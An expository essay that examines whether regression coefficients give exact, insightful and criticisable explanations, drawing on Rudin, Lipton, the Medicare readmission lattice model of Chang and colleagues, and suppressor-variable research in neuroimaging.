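# Whether interpretable regression models give unequivocal explanations that support scientific insight and expert criticism

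## Transparent models and the three parts of the claim

A regression model is a formula that predicts an outcome from one or more inputs. A computer chooses the numbers in the formula so that its predictions fit past data. People then use it to predict new cases, such as a patient's risk of returning to hospital or an applicant's chance of repaying a loan. A regression formula often fits on one line, whereas the formulas in newer machine learning methods, such as deep neural networks, are too long for anyone to follow. Some researchers conclude that a regression formula is its own explanation, and that people who know the subject can read it, learn from it and object to it.

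### A regression with two inputs

Gelman and Hill (2007), in the textbook chapter *Linear regression*, predict the cognitive test scores of 434 American children aged three and four. They use two facts about each child's mother: whether she finished high school (1 if she did, 0 if not) and her score on an IQ test. Their fitted model is

score = 25.73 + 5.95 × (mother finished high school) + 0.564 × (mother's IQ)

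The numbers 5.95 and 0.564 are the coefficients, or weights. The model multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds the results to a starting number, 25.73. For a child whose mother finished high school and has an IQ of 100, the prediction is 25.73 + 5.95 + 56.4, or about 88. For a child whose mother has the same IQ but did not finish, it is about 82. The starting number is the prediction for a child whose mother had no diploma and an IQ of zero. No such mother exists, so the number serves only as a baseline. The model is fitted by least squares, which means the three numbers are those that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores.

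Several common models extend this one. Logistic regression handles yes-or-no outcomes by using the weighted sum as the logarithm of the odds. Survival regression handles waiting times, such as the days until a patient is back in hospital, by using the weighted sum as the logarithm of the hazard (the momentary rate at which the event happens). Each coefficient is then a log hazard ratio, and a one-unit rise in the input multiplies the hazard by the exponential of that coefficient. An additive model gives each input its own curve instead of a fixed multiplier, and sums the curves.

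### Black boxes and explanations made afterwards

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for preferring such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), an essay that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019. She defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. By this definition, even a simple model is a black box if it is proprietary. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, seems from its documentation to be a fairly simple formula, but the company keeps it secret.

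A post hoc explanation describes a trained model's behaviour using a separate method, applied after training. Often the method is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Another popular method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory. An inherently interpretable model needs no such method, because people can read its own coefficients, curves or rules. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model by the constraints its makers impose to suit the subject, such as a cap on the number of inputs or a requirement that predicted risk never fall as a certain input rises. Another constraint is to use whole-number weights, which yields scoring systems that doctors can memorise.

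### Rudin's argument

People tolerate black boxes in courts and hospitals largely because they assume that a readable model would predict less well. Rudin denies that this is generally true, especially for structured data, meaning tables whose columns each represent something meaningful, such as age or number of past offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data. On records from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors, had error rates similar to those of a computer-generated list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest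 for everyone else.

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect such cases. Finite data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large collection of them probably includes a readable one. This argument is about likelihood, and the evidence for it comes from individual cases. Rudin allows that some high-stakes task might require a black box, but reports never having encountered one. Even when a readable model exists, searching for the best short model is computationally hard, and someone who knows the subject has to decide what "readable" should mean in that field.

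The other half of the argument concerns post hoc explanations and is mostly logical. If an explanation matched everything the black box computes, it would be the same function and could replace the black box. Any explanation worth having alongside the original must therefore differ from it somewhere. An explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Even when the two models' predictions agree, they may use different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model can approximate COMPAS by using race even if COMPAS does not use it.

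This argument applies most strongly to explanations meant to imitate a whole model, and less to those that claim less. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that a counterfactual explanation ("with $1,000 less debt you would have got the loan") can be perfectly true of the model even though a separate algorithm produced it. Its fault is that it covers only one case.

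Rudin also raises practical objections to black boxes. Judges often know things that are not in the database, but they cannot adjust a score for them without knowing what it already includes. COMPAS scores do not account for how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not realise this. Long questionnaires are also prone to typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake (about 73%, if the errors are independent). And anyone who suspects a fault in an explained black box must debug both the black box and the model that explains it. Rudin therefore suggests a possible rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are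 on the same task.

### Following the whole, the parts or the training

Rudin writes about models that people can understand. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three ways to understand a model.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can hold all of it in mind and, in reasonable time, work through every step from the inputs and coefficients to the prediction. The test-score formula easily meets this standard, but a regression with thousands of inputs does not. Lipton notes that a large enough linear model or rule list could be less transparent in this sense than a compact neural network.

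A model is *decomposable* if each input, coefficient and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. People usually mean this when they call regression readable, since they can look at one coefficient and ignore the others. But a coefficient is hard to interpret if its input has no clear meaning. Sokol and Vogt describe a short linear model whose inputs are the output of some complex transformation, which makes all of its visible weights unintelligible. Lipton worries instead that a coefficient's apparent meaning can depend on what else is in the model. For example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. The change is milder in Gelman and Hill's test-score example, where the coefficient for the mother's schooling is 12 when schooling is the only input and 6 when IQ is added.

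*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. One can prove that fitting a linear model will arrive at a unique solution, whereas nobody can guarantee in advance that the methods for training deep networks will work on a new problem. Lipton thinks linear models have an uncontroversial advantage in this respect. Whether they have an advantage in the other two senses depends on the particular model, and linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to predict as well as deep ones, which makes them less decomposable. The claim that linear models are interpretable can therefore be checked only once it specifies in which sense and for whom. Sokol and Vogt observe that the word "interpretable" presupposes a reader, usually one with both technical training and knowledge of the subject.

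### What the explanation is an explanation of

Someone who asks "why?" about the test-score formula may mean one of three things. They may want to know why the prediction for one child is 88, and the sum above is a complete answer. They may want to know how the model works for any child, and the formula is the answer. Or they may want to know why some children score higher than others, which is a question about children that can't necessarily be answered from the formula.

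Gelman and Hill's analysis shows how much a model can differ from the phenomenon it describes. In one of their models, each additional point of maternal IQ adds 0.564 to the predicted test score whether or not the mother finished high school, because the model allows only one slope. When they inspect the data, the slopes look quite different for the two groups, so they fit a model that lets the slope vary by group. In the new model, each IQ point goes with 1.1 points of test score among children whose mothers did not finish high school, and with 0.6 among the others. The claim that an IQ point counts the same in both groups therefore described the children poorly, even though it was an exact description of the earlier model.

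Even when a formula matches the averages well, its coefficients can be interpreted in two ways. Under what Gelman and Hill call the predictive interpretation, the coefficient 5.95 compares the scores of different children whose mothers have equal IQs but unequal schooling. Under the counterfactual interpretation, it is the gain to expect for one child if that child's mother had finished school and nothing else had changed. Gelman and Hill warn that the counterfactual interpretation can be inappropriate without strong assumptions. The two inputs together also account for only 21% of the variation in scores.

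In the essay arguing for interpretable models, Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, "as opposed to an explanation of how the world ...". Rudin adds in an appendix that in a purely predictive model, such as one for recidivism, the importance of a variable does not reflect a causal relationship.

The physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) give this distinction names in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They use "interpretability" for the ability to understand a model's inner workings, and "explainability" for the ability to connect those workings with existing knowledge of the subject. (Rudin uses "explainable" differently, for a black box with a post hoc explanation attached.) On their account, Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable with the wrong gravitational constant,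 because interpretability depends mainly on the formula's form. They hold that explainability requires some interpretability, but that many models are interpretable without being explainable. For example, one can inspect the patterns that an image network has learned and still be unable to relate them to anything physical.

Other recent work warns against treating an explanation of a model as an explanation of the world. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) separates "model explanations" from "world explanations" and lists presenting a model's correlations as explanations of real events among the field's errors. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that accurate predictions and a faithful explanation do not together establish that a model works the way the phenomenon does. That paper is about black boxes, but the same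 difficulty applies to a regression that supplies its own faithful explanation.

### The claim in three parts

A strong statement of the case for regression comes from Chang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, who built a survival regression to predict which Medicare patients would return to hospital or die. Each coefficient in a regression, they write, has an "unequivocal interpretation", and their model "admits an unequivocal ground-truth explanation", which one finds by looking at the coefficients. They also call more interpretable models "more trustworthy and insightful", and hold that interpretability helps practitioners to understand a model's risks and biases. This amounts to three claims:

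1. The coefficients explain the model exactly.
2. Reading them gives scientific insight.
3. Experts can use them to find and correct the model's faults.

Exactness is a claim about the model and its predictions, and we can check much of it mathematically. Chang and colleagues interpret a coefficient as the expected change in the response when one input changes by one unit and the others stay fixed. The claim that such explanations are "unequivocal" is doubtful, because a precisely defined coefficient can still mislead, as the flu example suggests, or differ greatly between two models that predict equally well.

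A claim of insight is about the phenomenon, so it needs evidence from outside the formula. The advocates partly accept this. Xia, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) heterogeneous survivor bias-corrected treatment effects*, aim for a model whose components people can relate to things observable in the real world, not just read. Chang and colleagues likewise say that a model must adjust for biases in the data before anyone can interpret its predicted treatment effects causally. Lipton grants that linear models seem to have the better track record in studying the natural world, but sees no theoretical reason why that must be so.

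The claim about experts depends partly on the experts themselves, who must understand the coefficients, know enough to recognise a wrong one, and improve the model by correcting it. Rudin and colleagues say that an interpretable model lets its users decide whether to trust it, and that they may well decide not to. Rudin's main example of successful criticism is the New York grid project, where being able to interpret results helped the team correct problems in the dataset and exposed false assumptions about how the data had been produced. This is a participant's report of one project, so it is good evidence that such criticism can work but little evidence of how often it does.

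## A hospital readmission model presented as its own explanation

Chang and colleagues offer an "unequivocal" explanation of a model built for Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The model predicts how long each patient will go before death or an unplanned return to hospital. Returns soon after discharge are expensive (those within 30 days cost about $41.3 billion for American adults in 2011), and Medicare penalises hospitals for them. The agency that runs Medicare commissioned the study for its first AI competition and supplied the billing records. The model's arithmetic is as exact as that of the test-score formula, but much longer.

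### From billing codes to yes-or-no inputs

The records cover a 5% national sample of Medicare patients from 2008 to 2012. Chang and colleagues trained the model on about 1.2 million hospital stays from 2009 to 2011 and tested it on about 400,000 from 2012, so the test measures how well the model predicts outcomes in a later year. They used the 2008 records, which give only the quarter of each claim, to fill in patients' earlier histories. In the training data, about 17% of stays were followed within 30 days by an unplanned readmission, and another 3% by death.

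A medical claim is mostly a list of codes recorded for billing. The team grouped the diagnosis and procedure codes into broader clinical categories and counted how often each category appeared in the current stay and in each of the four preceding quarters. They added race, markers of chronic disease, scores for how well patients managed everyday activities, and rough measures of how urban and well-off each patient's county was. This gave 1,072 numbers per stay.

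Most of these numbers were zero for most patients and very large for a few, and logistic regression fitted the large ones badly. The team therefore replaced each number with a series of yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the stay lasted at least one day, and chose the cut-offs based on the distribution of the data. This produced 3,143 inputs.

The recoding puts all the coefficients on one scale, so a reader can rank them by size, but it also spreads the effect of one quantity over several coefficients. For example, one input records whether a patient's disability score in the previous quarter was at least 6.125, and another whether it was at least 13.5. For a patient who scored 15, the model adds both coefficients, so neither alone shows how it treats that score. In the first week after discharge, reaching 6.125 is associated with lower risk and reaching 13.5 with higher risk.

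### Risk by week and by group

The model predicts the hazard, which Chang and colleagues hold constant within each of four periods: the first week after discharge, weeks two to four, weeks five to nine, and all later time. In each period,

log hazard = baseline + sum of (coefficient × input) + placement terms

The placement terms represent where the patient went after discharge, such as home or a nursing facility, and the team intends them as causal effects. The 30-day risk is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the daily hazards. If a patient's daily hazard is 0.010 in the first week, 0.007 in the next three weeks and 0.005 on the last two days, then H is 7 × 0.010 + 21 × 0.007 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.227, and the risk is 1 − e^(−0.227), or about 20%.

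An ordinary survival regression uses the same baseline and coefficients for everyone. Chang and colleagues let them differ between groups of patients, an idea they took from neural networks. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and is a linear regression within each one. However, the regions are learned in training and are hard to describe. Chang and colleagues wanted similar flexibility with regions that people could name.

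The model groups hospital stays by 26 diagnostic categories, three levels of complication, five race categories and 32 types of medical history. The history types come from compressing the past year's codes into five scores and splitting each score at its median, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. This gives 12,480 possible groups in total, with fewer than a hundred training stays each on average, so fitting every group separately would mostly capture noise.

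The model therefore builds each group's value from general and finer terms. According to the supplement to an earlier preprint by Chang and colleagues, a group's baseline is the sum of an overall value, one term each for its diagnosis, history and complications, and one term for each pair of these. In the fitting procedure, the expected size of a term falls tenfold at each step from general to fine. A rare combination thus gets a baseline close to what its broader categories predict, unless its own data strongly support a different value.

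In that specification, the baselines and placement effects vary by diagnosis, history and complications, but the coefficients of the 3,143 inputs vary only by race. A past procedure therefore adds the same amount to the log hazard for a burns patient as for a heart patient of the same race. This restriction makes the model easier to read, but 3,143 inputs, five race categories and four periods still give 62,860 coefficients, many of which the fitting procedure pushes towards zero. The published article shows the 40 largest for the first week, and a supplement gives a fuller account.

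In Lipton's terms, such a model is largely decomposable, since most inputs have a plain meaning and a reader can look up any coefficient. But it is not simulatable, because nobody could hold it all in mind. The history types are harder to interpret than the other groups, since each depends on weighted combinations of many codes. Chang and colleagues reply that the rules for assigning these types convert easily into inequalities on small sets of the original inputs.

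### Three levels of interpretability

Chang and colleagues rank models by level of interpretability. At the lowest level, *computational* interpretability, a person can trace how the inputs produce the prediction. They include ReLU networks and large regressions at this level, but exclude XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and most other deep networks.

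The next level is *comprehensible*. People can process only so much information, so they may be able to trace a calculation without understanding how the model behaves. Chang and colleagues take their list of helpful properties from *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021): additivity, sparsity (using few inputs), linearity, smoothness, monotonicity (an effect that never changes direction) and ease of drawing.

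The highest level is *mechanistically meaningful*. Models at this level often use knowledge of the subject in their structure, and often support causal interpretations.

In this scheme, exactness is a property of the lowest level, and some neural networks have it too. Within the region a patient falls into, a ReLU network is a regression, and existing software can extract its exact coefficients. Chang and colleagues write that their regression provides an "exact gold-standard global interpretation" that black boxes cannot. Their claim holds against XGBoost, but the regression's advantage over a ReLU network has to come from the higher levels, where the groups have names and the coefficients relate to medicine.

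The higher levels are harder to check. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* notes that interpretability has no common quantitative measure, and rates models on each property separately, from "cannot satisfy" to "automatically satisfies". Chang and colleagues instead use their own judgement to give each model a single rating, and their ratings are not entirely consistent. They describe large regressions as computationally interpretable, but rate a logistic regression fitted to the thousands of recoded inputs as comprehensible. They also rate their full model as mechanistic and its prediction-only version as comprehensible, so the higher rating seems to depend on the placement terms and is little evidence of whether the thousands of other coefficients correspond to mechanisms.

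### Accuracy on the 2012 stays

The main results for predicting return or death within 30 days are:

| Model | Authors' rating | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model with placement terms | Mechanistic | 0.750 | 0.475 |
| Prediction-only version | Comprehensible | 0.751 | 0.477 |
| ReLU neural network | Computational | 0.750 | 0.481 |
| Logistic regression, recoded inputs | Comprehensible | 0.747 | 0.448 |
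| XGBoost, without recoding | None | 0.741 | 0.465 |
| Logistic regression, without recoding | Comprehensible | 0.666 | 0.484 |

An AUROC of 0.750 means that, given one patient who returned or died and one who did neither, the model assigns the higher risk to the first patient three times in four. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the share of flagged patients who return or die, averaged over different thresholds for flagging. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.18.

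When the team repeatedly resampled the test data, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.003. The full model leads logistic regression by one standard deviation in AUROC, which is too small to mean much, though its lead in AUPRC is larger. It leads XGBoost by three standard deviations in AUROC, but the comparison is uneven because XGBoost did not get the recoded inputs. Decision trees choose their own cut-offs, so recoding would probably help XGBoost less than it helps a regression, but the published table does not show how much it would help. In the preprint by Chang and colleagues, XGBoost scored 0.758, the new model 0.757 and logistic regression 0.755. The results are best treated as a tie, which is enough to support the claim that a readable model need not predict worse here.

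Chang and colleagues credit much of the accuracy to preparing the data, but the benefit of the recoding is uncertain. In the published table, logistic regression without recoding has the highest AUPRC, 0.484, but an AUROC of 0.666, the same as a model restricted to the inputs of LACE, a simple readmission index. The pairing looks like a copying error, and the preprint gives an AUROC of 0.731 and an AUPRC of 0.381. Recoding raised the AUROC by 0.081 according to the published figures, but by only 0.024 according to the preprint.

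Readable models were not always accurate either. The team rated one standard survival regression comprehensible, but it scored 0.533, barely better than chance. They needed several attempts at modelling how risk changes over time to find a readable model that predicted well.

Logistic regression often predicts readmission about as well as more complex machine learning methods. *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions*, a 2026 study, cites a meta-analysis in which machine learning improved AUROC by 0.03 on average, and a review that found no overall advantage over logistic regression. Published scores range from 0.60 to 0.63 for some general populations, and up to 0.88 for specific high-risk groups with rich data. Billing records may hold too little information about who will return for any method to do much better. If so, even a perfectly explained model leaves out much of what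 sends people back to hospital.

From the coefficients, Chang and colleagues report that the hazard is generally highest in the first week. They also report that the inputs SHAP ranks as important differ from those with the largest coefficients. They acknowledge that the fitting needs high-precision arithmetic and that the number of groups can exhaust a computer's memory. Someone must also decide which groupings make sense. Chang and colleagues consider this a deliberate feature of the method, but accept that others may call it a limitation. They grant that black boxes remain useful when someone needs only a prediction or an average treatment effect.

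The MEDLINE record for Chang and colleagues' article lists each of the eight authors under one of two companies, Sound Prediction Inc. and Mederrata Research Inc. The article itself also lists public and clinical institutions, including the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Members of the team have since used the same kind of model to study care after discharge, as Xia and colleagues describe. The evidence for the method comes largely from its developers. Outsiders with access to the Medicare data could recompute the accuracy figures, but they have no comparable way to check the interpretability ratings.

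### Choosing the groups and shrinking their effects

Joshua Chang's *A renormalization-group inspired lattice-based framework for piecewise generalized linear models* (2026) turns the approach into a general method. Chang, the last author of the readmission study, works at the NIH Clinical Center and also lists both companies as affiliations. The renormalization group is a set of techniques in physics for relating descriptions of a system at coarse and fine scales. In this framework, any regression coefficient can be the sum of a global term, terms for single groupings, terms for pairs of groupings, and so on. The groupings form a grid, or lattice, whose cells are the individual groups.

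People choose the grid before fitting the model, whereas fitting a decision tree or neural network determines its regions. Chang advises starting with the scientific questions. For example, a researcher who suspects that a treatment works differently in men and women would make sex one dimension. Established thresholds, such as the blood-sugar level that defines diabetes, can serve as boundaries. Researchers can add other dimensions later, using statistical searches for inputs that predict well.

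The grid cannot be very fine. If there are N cases, p coefficients per group and d continuous inputs to divide, the number of bins for each input should stay below (N/p)^(1/d). With a thousand cases per coefficient, that allows about ten bins per input with three inputs but only about four with five. Chang acknowledges that this limits the detail available when many factors matter.

The other main ingredient is a rule for shrinking the finer terms. Suppose a group has n cases, and its data suggest that a coefficient should differ from the coarser estimate by some amount. In the simplest case, the method keeps only a fraction s of that difference:

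s = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single observation, and τ is the size of difference the modeller expects in advance. The fraction also measures how much complexity the new term adds, from 0 for none to 1 for a completely free parameter. If the true difference is zero, any added complexity can only make predictions worse. Chang therefore limits the total for each group to half a parameter, so with p coefficients each one may have an s of at most 1/(2p). This leads to the rule

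τ ≤ σ / √(2pn)

If τ is set exactly at this limit, the first formula gives s = 1/(2p + 1). With one coefficient per group, the model keeps a third of the difference that the data suggest, and with ten it keeps about a twentieth. This fraction doesn't depend on the group's size.

In the preprint's model, the expected difference fell tenfold at each finer step, whereas the new rule allows larger differences in smaller groups because their data are noisier. The two rules can therefore give different coefficients for the same group and the same data. Each set of coefficients would describe its own model exactly, but a reader could not treat either as a plain record of what happened to that group's patients.

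The derivation relies on approximations and describes average behaviour over many possible datasets. Chang recommends starting with the rule, then adjusting the settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. In most benchmark runs, Chang used a looser version that keeps about half of each difference.

### The lattice benchmarks

Chang compared the method with seven others on 11 public datasets, which had between 270 and 98,050 cases. It had the highest AUROC on three (Heart, Madelon and Spambase) and the second highest on two (German credit and Electricity). On the other six it placed between fourth and sixth. Some of its leads were small. On Heart, which has only 270 patients, it scored 0.907 and the runner-up scored 0.892, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of its own score across the five test portions (0.039).

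That runner-up was the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model that can also include joint effects for pairs of inputs. It beat the lattice method on six datasets, mostly larger ones, and tied on a seventh. Between them, these two readable methods had the best score on seven of the 11 datasets. Black boxes led on the other four, including Bioresponse, where the inputs describe molecules and have no obvious groupings. The benchmarks therefore support readable models in general more than the lattice method in particular.

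The three winning lattice models also differ in readability. For Heart, Chang grouped patients by type of chest pain and heart scan result, which a doctor could easily follow. For Madelon and Spambase, the groups have no plain meaning because they came from principal components, which are weighted blends of many inputs. Chang and colleagues had placed principal components on the lowest level of their ladder.

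Chang also tailored the grid and settings to each dataset. The script for one dataset is named "improve_adult_v30", which suggests many attempts. If Chang used the same cross-validation scores to guide those attempts and to report the results, the scores would overstate how well the method does on new data. The paper also includes a prompt that asks a language model to propose grids and refine them using validation results. This could save experts work, but a grid found that way may not reflect what they know about the subject.

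The comparison leaves out tabular foundation models, a newer class of black box in which a network is trained in advance on many tables and then applied to a new one. *TabBioMed* (2026) compared 21 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Foundation models took several of the top places overall and appeared in the top five on 88 datasets, compared with 57 for tree-based methods and 41 for classical baselines. Chang's results show that a lattice regression can compete with older black boxes on some tables, but not how it would perform against foundation models.

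## What a regression coefficient states exactly

Chang and colleagues define a coefficient as the change in the response "while fixing the other predictors". The response could mean the model's prediction or what actually happens to patients. If it means the prediction, the definition is true by arithmetic and no data could overturn it, because one more unit of an input adds its coefficient to the weighted sum, whatever values the inputs had before. If it means what happens to patients, the definition is an empirical claim about people who differ on one input and match on the rest, and it holds only as far as the formula fits them.

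Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction for models in general in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*. They split an explanation into evidence, which is objective information taken from the model (such as its coefficients), and interpretation, which is the meaning people give to that evidence. They compare an interpretation to an experimental hypothesis, which has to be testable. They reject a sharp division between inherently interpretable models and the rest because even in a regression, where the evidence is easy to obtain, someone still has to interpret it.

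### The length-of-stay coefficient

The length of the hospital stay is the most predictive single input in the readmission model. Chang and colleagues report a log hazard ratio of 0.97 for a stay of less than a full day, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 0.98. The model therefore multiplies the hazard of return or death for these patients by about 2.6 (e^0.97).

That number means little without its comparison group. The model's input is whether the stay lasted at least one day, and the coefficient for "yes" is −0.97, which multiplies the hazard by about 0.38. Chang and colleagues reversed the comparison in their text, describing the effect of a stay shorter than one day. The number also applies only to the first week after discharge, because the effect disappears after that, as they note in the supplement to the preprint. The model adjusts each coefficient for the patient's race, so 0.97 seems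 to be the part that all patients share.

A hazard 2.6 times as high does not make the risk 2.6 times as high. If a patient's daily hazard after a longer stay is 0.001, the risk of returning or dying in the first week is 0.7%, compared with 1.8% for an otherwise identical patient who stayed less than a day. That is a difference of about one percentage point. If the daily hazard after a longer stay is 0.05, the same coefficient raises the risk from 30% to 60%, a difference of about 30 points. Over 30 days the risk is multiplied by less, because the coefficient applies only in the first week. The risk for the patient in the earlier example rises from 20% to 29%. In logistic regression, too, the change in probability depends on the patient's starting probability.

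### Units, reference groups and other inputs

In the test-score model, the coefficient for maternal IQ is 0.564 per point, much smaller than the 5.95 for finishing high school. If we measure IQ in steps of 15 points, its coefficient becomes 8.5 and is now the larger of the two, although every prediction stays the same. Comparing coefficients to gauge the influence of one input against another therefore requires a common scale. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, count the ability to make such comparisons as a strength of linear models.

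Chang and colleagues put the inputs on a common scale by recoding them all as yes-or-no, but a coefficient then depends on the chosen cut-off, just as it would otherwise depend on the unit. For example, a coefficient for staying at least one day measures a different comparison from a coefficient for staying at least two. If very few patients have a "yes" for some input, its coefficient can be large but barely affect the predictions overall.

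The choice of reference group can change a coefficient's sign. Suppose a model gives patients with no complications a log hazard of 0, those with ordinary complications 0.2, and those with major complications 0.5. Ordinary complications have a coefficient of 0.2 and look harmful if the reference is "none", but have a coefficient of −0.3 and look protective if it is "major", although the predictions are identical. In a model that pulls small coefficients towards zero, as the readmission model does, the choice of reference can also change the predictions, because it determines which differences the fitting procedure shrinks.

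Adding or removing other inputs changes the question as well. The coefficient for schooling was 12 on its own and 6 once the model included IQ. In least squares, the two are linked by an exact rule:

coefficient alone = coefficient with IQ included + (IQ coefficient × average IQ gap)

The coefficients imply that mothers who finished high school had IQs about ten points higher on average than mothers who did not, and 5.95 + 0.564 × 10 is about 12. Both 5.95 and 12 are correct, but only 5.95 compares children whose mothers have the same IQ.

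### Inputs that cannot move separately

Changing one input in a regression formula while holding the others fixed can describe an impossible patient. The readmission model has one input for stays of at least one day and another for stays of more than 30 days, and no patient can have "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. The coefficient of 0.97 therefore compares stays of less than a day with stays from one day up to the next cut-off, not with all longer stays. The model adds further coefficients for month-long stays. These stays also had a lower risk in the first week, so their gap from very short stays could be wider than 0.97.

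Likewise, the positive coefficient for disability scores of at least 13.5 compares those patients only with patients in the band just below. Whether they are at higher risk than patients who scored under 6.125 depends on the sum of the coefficients for the cut-offs from 6.125 to 13.5. The lowest group probably also includes patients with no score, because the scores come from claims for nursing facilities and home care, and some patients used neither.

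The placement terms are also cumulative. Chang and colleagues rank destinations by intensity of care and use inputs that amount to "at least home care" and "at least a nursing facility", so a reader has to add two coefficients to compare a nursing facility with an ordinary discharge home.

In all these cases each coefficient still describes a real step between neighbouring groups, but when diagnoses overlap it may not. For the current stay, Chang and colleagues counted diagnoses at two levels of a standard classification, so someone with heart disease would also count as having circulatory disease. If the coefficients are 0.3 for circulatory disease and 0.2 for heart disease, the model adds 0.5 for a patient with heart disease. Read literally, the 0.3 applies to someone who has circulatory disease but none of its subtypes, and if the subtypes cover the whole category, there is no such person.

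The split between 0.3 and 0.2 is also partly arbitrary, so the data support the total of 0.5 much better than either part. If we raised the broad coefficient to 0.4 and lowered every subtype's coefficient by 0.1, predictions for patients with exactly one subtype would not change. Only data from patients with several subtypes could distinguish the two versions. If the model used raw counts instead of yes-or-no inputs, both versions would give every patient the same prediction, and the choice between them would depend entirely on the fitting procedure's penalty on large coefficients.

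### A large weight for an uninformative input

A coefficient can also be large for an input that is unrelated to the outcome. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains how this happens in brain recordings. For example, one sensor, x₁, might pick up a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, while another, x₂, picks up only the heartbeat. The model x₁ − x₂ then recovers the signal. If the signal is 1 and the heartbeat is 3, the sensors read 4 and 3, and the difference is 1. If the signal is −1 and the heartbeat is still 3, they read 2 and 3, and the difference is −1. The weight of x₂ is −1, as large in magnitude as that of x₁, though x₂ alone gives no information about the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

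The weight of −1 correctly describes the model, and it also correctly describes the world if x₁ is held fixed. When x₁ is 4, a heartbeat of 3 means that the signal is 1, and a heartbeat of 4 means that it is 0. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a suppressor as independent of the outcome by itself, but dependent on it given the other inputs. It is a mistake to drop this condition and conclude that x₂ is related to the signal. A stronger heartbeat raises both readings equally and leaves the prediction unchanged.

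The uninformative input can have the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition that the model should detect, and the other has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive a formula for such cases. If only x₁ contains the signal, the best weights satisfy

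w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in each input, and c is the correlation between the two noises. The suppressor gets some weight whenever c is not zero. However, the formula also shows that the most striking ratios are partly a matter of units. If we rescale the inputs so that their noise has the same spread, the ratio becomes −c, which can never exceed 1 in size. In the example with the doubled weight, rescaling reduces the useless channel's weight to about three quarters of the useful one's. That is still far too large for a reader who takes weight as a sign of relevance.

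Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the reader wants to know. Under Wilming and colleagues' tentative definition, an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome by itself. That suits a scientist who wants to know where in the brain a signal appears, but an engineer deciding which sensors the model needs would have to count x₂ as important, because predictions get worse without it. Wilming and colleagues also accept that real suppressors usually have some relation to the outcome, and that in those cases the correct importance is unclear. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, how often suppressors distort explanations in practice is hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields.

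### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose a correction for people who want to learn about the brain. They replace each weight with a number based on the covariance between that input and the model's output, and call the resulting set of numbers an activation pattern. For a model with one output,

pattern = (covariance matrix of the inputs × weights) / variance of the output

In the heartbeat example, the output is the pure signal, which is unrelated to x₂, so the pattern for x₂ is zero. If the inputs are all uncorrelated, each input's pattern is proportional to its weight times its variance, so an input is related to the output exactly when its weight is non-zero. Haufe and colleagues say that brain recordings hardly ever meet this condition.

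They tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true map of the signal. Penalising large weights, a common way to make models simpler and more stable, raised this to 0.65 or 0.76 depending on the penalty, but the weights still highlighted an area that contained interference and no signal. The patterns had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the true map.

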